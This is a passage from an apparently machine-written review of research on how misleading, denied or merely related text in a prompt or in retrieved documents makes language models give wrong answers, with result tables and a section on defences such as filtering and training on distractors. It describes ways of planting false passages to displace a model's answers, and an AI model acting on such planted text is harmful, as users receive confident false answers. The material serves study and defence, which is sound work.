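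They then used 21,919 prompts, each with a true and a false answer, and placed a sentence such as "Do not think of Guam" before each prompt up to five times. Adding the sentence once made the false answer more probable than the true one in many more cases, and repeating it increased the effect. True denials had a similar effect for four types of fact. When the sentence named the true answer instead, the models became more accurate.

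The models became more likely to give an answer when the prompt denied it or told them not to think of it, so obedience cannot explain these results. Copying can explain most of them. The best evidence for competition is a test that named a country in the prompt instead of a language, for example "France" when the false answer was "French". Hijacking still worked, but the two words look alike and the test covered only one type of fact. Jiang and colleagues did not test invented subjects or unrelated sentences of the same length.

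Fouilhé and colleagues told Pythia models that a wrong city either was or was not a country's capital, then asked for the capital. As a control, one version put 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between the denial and the question. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the models gave the wrong city a higher probability than the right one.

| Weights | Asserted | Denied | Denied, then unrelated text |
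|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 96 | 97 | 94 |
| 410 million | 89 | 81 | 84 |
| 1.4 billion | 47 | 27 | 83 |
| 2.8 billion | 29 | 9 | 64 |
| 6.9 billion | 54 | 23 | 52 |
| 12 billion | 51 | 9 | 26 |

Denying that the wrong city was the capital misled the two smallest models almost as much as asserting that it was. In the largest, a denial just before the question may have done no harm, since models with 1.4 billion or more weights name at least 85% of capitals correctly without any misleading statement. But adding unrelated text after the denial made the wrong city much more likely in all of these models. That text, a passage about plant cells, mentions no cities, so it cannot have added a competing answer. Perhaps it weakened the effect of "not" more than the effect of the city's name.

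Asserting the wrong capital four or eight times had little more effect than asserting it twice.

### The associative memory theory

To explain context hijacking, Jiang and colleagues compare a model to a memory in which every word of the prompt is a clue. In their theory, each word stands for a list of yes-or-no concepts, such as being French or being a capital. The distance D between two words is the number of concepts on which they differ. For a given answer, each clue appears in the prompt with a probability proportional to

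exp(−D/β)

where β sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. Jiang and colleagues proved that a transformer with one layer can recover the answer from enough clues. In the simplest version of the proof, the network scores each answer y by

score(y) = Σᵢ αᵢ

where the sum runs over the words that differ from y in exactly one concept, and αᵢ is the share of the prompt that word i makes up. Suppose a prompt has ten words, six of them close to "Paris" and two close to "Chicago". The scores are 0.6 and 0.2. Adding eight more words close to "Chicago" changes them to 0.33 and 0.56, and the answer becomes "Chicago", although every clue for "Paris" is still there. In small trained networks, mixing in clues for a second answer likewise shifted the output towards it.

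The theory ignores word order, so it predicts that a denial will work as well as an assertion. This is roughly true of the smallest Pythia models but not the larger ones. In the theory's simplest version, a word supports its neighbours but not itself, so the theory fits the substitution of "France" for "French" better than the main experiment, in which the prompt repeats the wrong answer. It also makes no prediction about fan, because the scores depend on the words in the prompt, not on how many facts the model has stored about the subject.

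### How much copying can explain

In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured copying in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models by putting an irrelevant sentence or a single random word before a question. Every word that had appeared in the prompt became more likely as the answer, even "Promotion" in reply to a question about the colour of mangoes. They call this effect contextual entrainment. Unlike the continuation of a repeated pattern, it can occur without the words before the copied one appearing again.

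The random words typically started with a probability between 0.001% and 0.1%, and mentioning them multiplied it by 10 to 100. Even the largest of these increases leaves a random word at about 10%, so copying alone would rarely change the answer. But if a wrong answer starts at 3%, a mention that multiplies its odds by 10 raises its probability to 24%, and one that multiplies them by 100 raises it to 76%. Copying could therefore cause errors mostly on facts that already have a strong competing answer, even if a mention raises every word's logit by the same amount.

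Competition in a stronger sense would mean that a mention raises associated words more than unassociated ones. One result counts against a simple version of this. "Japan is in Africa" raised "Africa" as the answer to a question about Greece more than "Japan is in Asia" raised "Asia", despite the stored association between Japan and Asia.

*From Architecture to Output* (2026) compares attention models, which can look back at earlier words, with state-space models, which compress what they have read into a running summary. Two models with 2.8 billion weights, one of each type, each answered only 3 of 200 questions from memory. When a 31-line text contained a false statement, attention models repeated it 91.1% of the time on average and state-space models 52.9%. The attention models repeated it at least 93.5% of the time even when they could give the right answer from memory. A model's tendency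 to repeat a planted statement therefore depends partly on how well it can copy from the prompt, regardless of which facts compete in its weights.

Future studies could measure the effects of copying and association separately. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines one score for how much a sentence in the prompt raises the probability of repeating that sentence, and another for how much it changes the probability of any other response. An attack that works only through copying should not favour associated answers that the prompt never mentions.

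### Forbidden words and hidden assumptions

People told not to think of a white bear often think of one. To test for the same effect in language models, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, gave nine open models 5,000 prompts of the form "do not mention X", followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text. The forbidden word became more likely, most of all when the other text was on a related topic. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no such effect.

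The advantage of related text suggests that associations contribute. But the main measure compares the word's probability with its probability after the longest texts, so a positive score may mean only that the word was mentioned recently. A better control would mention the word without forbidding it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) includes such a control, and its results indicate that the mention matters more than the prohibition. A concept is easiest to detect in a model's internal states after a plain mention, somewhat harder after an instruction to suppress it, and far harder when the prompt does not contain it.

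Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied the reverse situation, in which the forbidden word is the natural answer. Qwen2.5-7B had to complete 2,500 prompts such as "The capital of France is" without using the expected word. The probability of breaking the rule was approximately

σ(−2.95 + 2.76 P₀)

where P₀ is the word's probability without the rule and σ is the S-shaped function used earlier for model size and topic frequency. The formula gives 5% when P₀ is zero and 45% when it is one. A strong association can therefore defeat an instruction that the model would otherwise follow. In most failures the rule lowered the word's probability too little, but in 27% of them it raised it, compared with 13% of successes.

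A model's failure to correct a falsehood can also look like a failure to recall a fact. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) describes tests in which Minerva-7B, an open model, received the same false claims in five framings, always with an invitation to correct them. The model made errors on 29 of 125 prompts. The falsehood persisted when a question took it for granted, as in asking how many inhabitants "London, capital of France" has, but not when the prompt stated it openly and then asked for the truth. Both kinds of prompt contained the wrong city, so copying alone does not explain the difference. The model could still retrieve the right fact when the question called for it.

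Repeated pressure from a user may also cause a model to give a false answer. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) describes an experimental design that could separate this effect from competition among associated facts. After a model adopts a false answer in a conversation, the researchers either replace the message that triggered the change with neutral text of the same length or remove all the pressure. They also vary how plausible the false answer is. If persuasion is the cause, removing the pressure should restore the right answer, but a plausible false answer could still interfere as long as the prompt mentions it.

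### Related passages in retrieved documents

Many systems search a collection of documents and put the results in the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The results are often on topic but don't contain the answer, so they can easily introduce facts that compete with it.

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, define a passage's distracting effect as

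1 − P(no response | question, passage)

where the model has instructions to answer only if the passage contains the answer. They placed passages with scores below 0.2 or above 0.8 beside one that did contain the answer. Across seven open models, the weak distractors lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 percentage points and the strong ones by 5.9 to 11.5. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 81.1% to 80.1% with weak distractors and to 75.2% with strong ones. The strong distractors were passages that had already led models to answer when they should not have, so it is no surprise that they did more harm.

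A passage can mislead a model without asserting the wrong answer. One passage said it was a misconception that Willie Nelson's "On the Road Again" first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B then named that film, although the passage beside it identified the right one, *Honeysuckle Rose*. Amiraz and colleagues had a model write different types of distractors. On average, those that gave a wrong answer with a disclaimer were the most distracting, and those that only discussed a related topic were the least.

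*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compared random documents with misleading text written for each question. The table shows percentage accuracy on two tests that require combining facts from several documents.

| Model | Test | No added text | Random document | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MultihopRAG | 84.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Musique | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
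| DeepSeek-R1 | MultihopRAG | 70.0 | 41.0 | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Musique | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | MultihopRAG | 77.0 | 74.0 | 72.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Musique | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |

Misleading text harmed Gemini's performance far more than a random document did. For DeepSeek-R1, the random document did more harm than the misleading text on one test and nearly as much on the other, which interference between related facts cannot explain. On a third retrieval test, neither kind of text had much effect on Gemini.

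In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) make the cleanest comparison between passages that only mention a wrong answer and passages that assert it. They gave six open models 959 multiple-choice questions, each with an option to say that there was not enough information. For a question about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, one passage might truthfully give the figure for 2016, while another falsely gave that same figure for 2015. They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without any passage, so the models presumably knew most of the facts.

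| Passages in the prompt | Switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| True, but about another year, place or entity | 29.3% |
| False | 75.4% |
| True but about something else, plus the right answer | 0.9% |
| False, plus the right answer | 21.0% |

The models may have overlooked the year or place. When asked separately, they recognised only 62.4% of the true passages as not applying to the question. But even when they recognised that a passage did not apply, they chose the wrong answer 20.3% of the time. A related value can evidently displace a fact the model knows, even if the passage makes no false claim. Wang and colleagues did not test an unrelated passage containing the same value, so part of the effect could come from models copying a value regardless of whether the passage is related.

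The models chose the false answer 38.1% of the time when the planted false passage came before the correct one, but only 3.9% of the time when it came after. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) reports that the accuracy of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 fell steadily as more of the retrieved text was misleading, while their confidence in wrong answers rose.

These experiments show that related material in a prompt can displace an answer. None of them varied how many facts the model had stored about the subject of the question, or how often its training text mentioned that subject, so they don't show that having more stored facts about a subject makes this easier.

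### Defences and their costs

One defence is to filter out related passages that do not answer the question. Better search makes this harder, because the irrelevant passages it ranks highly are the ones that most resemble an answer. Amiraz and colleagues found that adding a second model to re-rank the results made the irrelevant passages near the top more distracting. A filter therefore has to check whether a passage applies to the question, not just whether it is on the same topic. As filters, the models that Wang and colleagues tested would have missed over a third of the inapplicable passages. Removing the passages they caught would probably still be safer than leaving them in, because the models often used passages they had recognised as inapplicable.

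Out-of-scope passages in *MisleadQA* also caused errors, even though every one stated which year, place or entity it was about. Telling models to use only passages that apply, and otherwise to decline to answer, roughly halved these errors, mainly because the models declined more often. The instruction also lowered accuracy even when the prompt contained the right answer.

Instructions to look for contradictions may be more useful for some kinds of error than for others. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) compares a prompt that asks for such a check with a method that also splits the task into steps. The method with steps did better when a passage named the wrong entity or contradicted itself. The simple prompt did about as well for outdated facts and distracting evidence.

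Training on distracting passages produces larger gains. Amiraz and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 800 questions, each with five passages, and tested it on other questions from the same collection.

| Passages used in training | Accuracy, answer not in the prompt | Accuracy, answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 12.8% | 56.7% |
| Ordinary search results | 21.0% | 62.4% |
| Re-ranked search results | 19.9% | 63.2% |
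| Strong distractors | 32.0% | 59.8% |

When no passage contained the answer, the model had to rely on its stored facts. The rise from 12.8% to 32.0% suggests that many of those facts were already in the weights and that the distractors had kept the model from using them. When the prompt did contain the answer, accuracy was about three points lower than with ordinary training.

Other forms of training can make performance worse. Lee and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights and tested it with misleading text on eleven tasks. Its average score was 24.6 without training and 25.0 with a warning in the prompt. Training on examples of good answers lowered the score to 16.7, apparently because the model lost other abilities. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised it to 31.5, and adding a reward for identifying the useful information in the prompt raised it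 to 33.4.

Another possible defence is to switch off some of the model's attention heads. Niu and colleagues found that 3–10% of heads were responsible for contextual entrainment, and that switching them off made the models answer much as they did without the distracting text. But models also need to use relevant text in a prompt, and in earlier experiments, strengthening heads that suppress copying made models worse at using true statements.

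### Whether stronger models resist

Stronger models resist some misleading prompts better. In tests by Fouilhé and colleagues on six types of fact, the smallest Qwen3 model repeated a bare false statement 76% of the time, while the largest, with 32 billion weights, did so 48% of the time. When a fluent passage elaborated on the same falsehood, the two models repeated it almost equally often, at 97% and 94%. Further training of the finished base model did not reliably help. It raised the share of answers drawn from stored knowledge by 21 percentage points in the instruction-following versions of Ministral but lowered it by 13 points in Qwen3.

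Models that score well on ordinary tests can also be misled. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average score in the study by Lee and colleagues, 77.8, but misleading text reduced it to 48.0. gpt-oss-120b fell from 72.0 to 50.2. Lee and colleagues also report a drop of about 80% in a small model with 8 billion weights, but their averaging method makes that figure depend heavily on one task, on which the model's score fell from 10.2 to 0.8.

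Many models stay accurate when given irrelevant material that contains no competing answer. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested open models on short chains of logical deductions surrounded by irrelevant rules. Several, including Qwen3.5 with 9 billion weights, made no errors with 128 irrelevant rules, but the accuracy of a 14-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% with 64 rules. Larger models and models trained in reasoning were not consistently more resistant.

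Some leading models from 2026 rely heavily on stored knowledge when search results are poor. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) describes a test on scientific questions in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave highly relevant answers but drew them mostly from stored knowledge. GPT-5.5 scored 0.417 out of 1 for how well the documents it cited supported its claims. Relying on stored knowledge protects a model from bad documents, but readers then see citations that do not support the answer.

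Instructions can matter as much as strength. GPT-5.5 rejected nearly all the false sentences in Jeripity Venkata's tests once it was told to use its own knowledge. No one appears to have repeated the context hijacking experiments on the leading models of 2026, so it is unknown whether mentioning or denying a competing answer can still change their answers.
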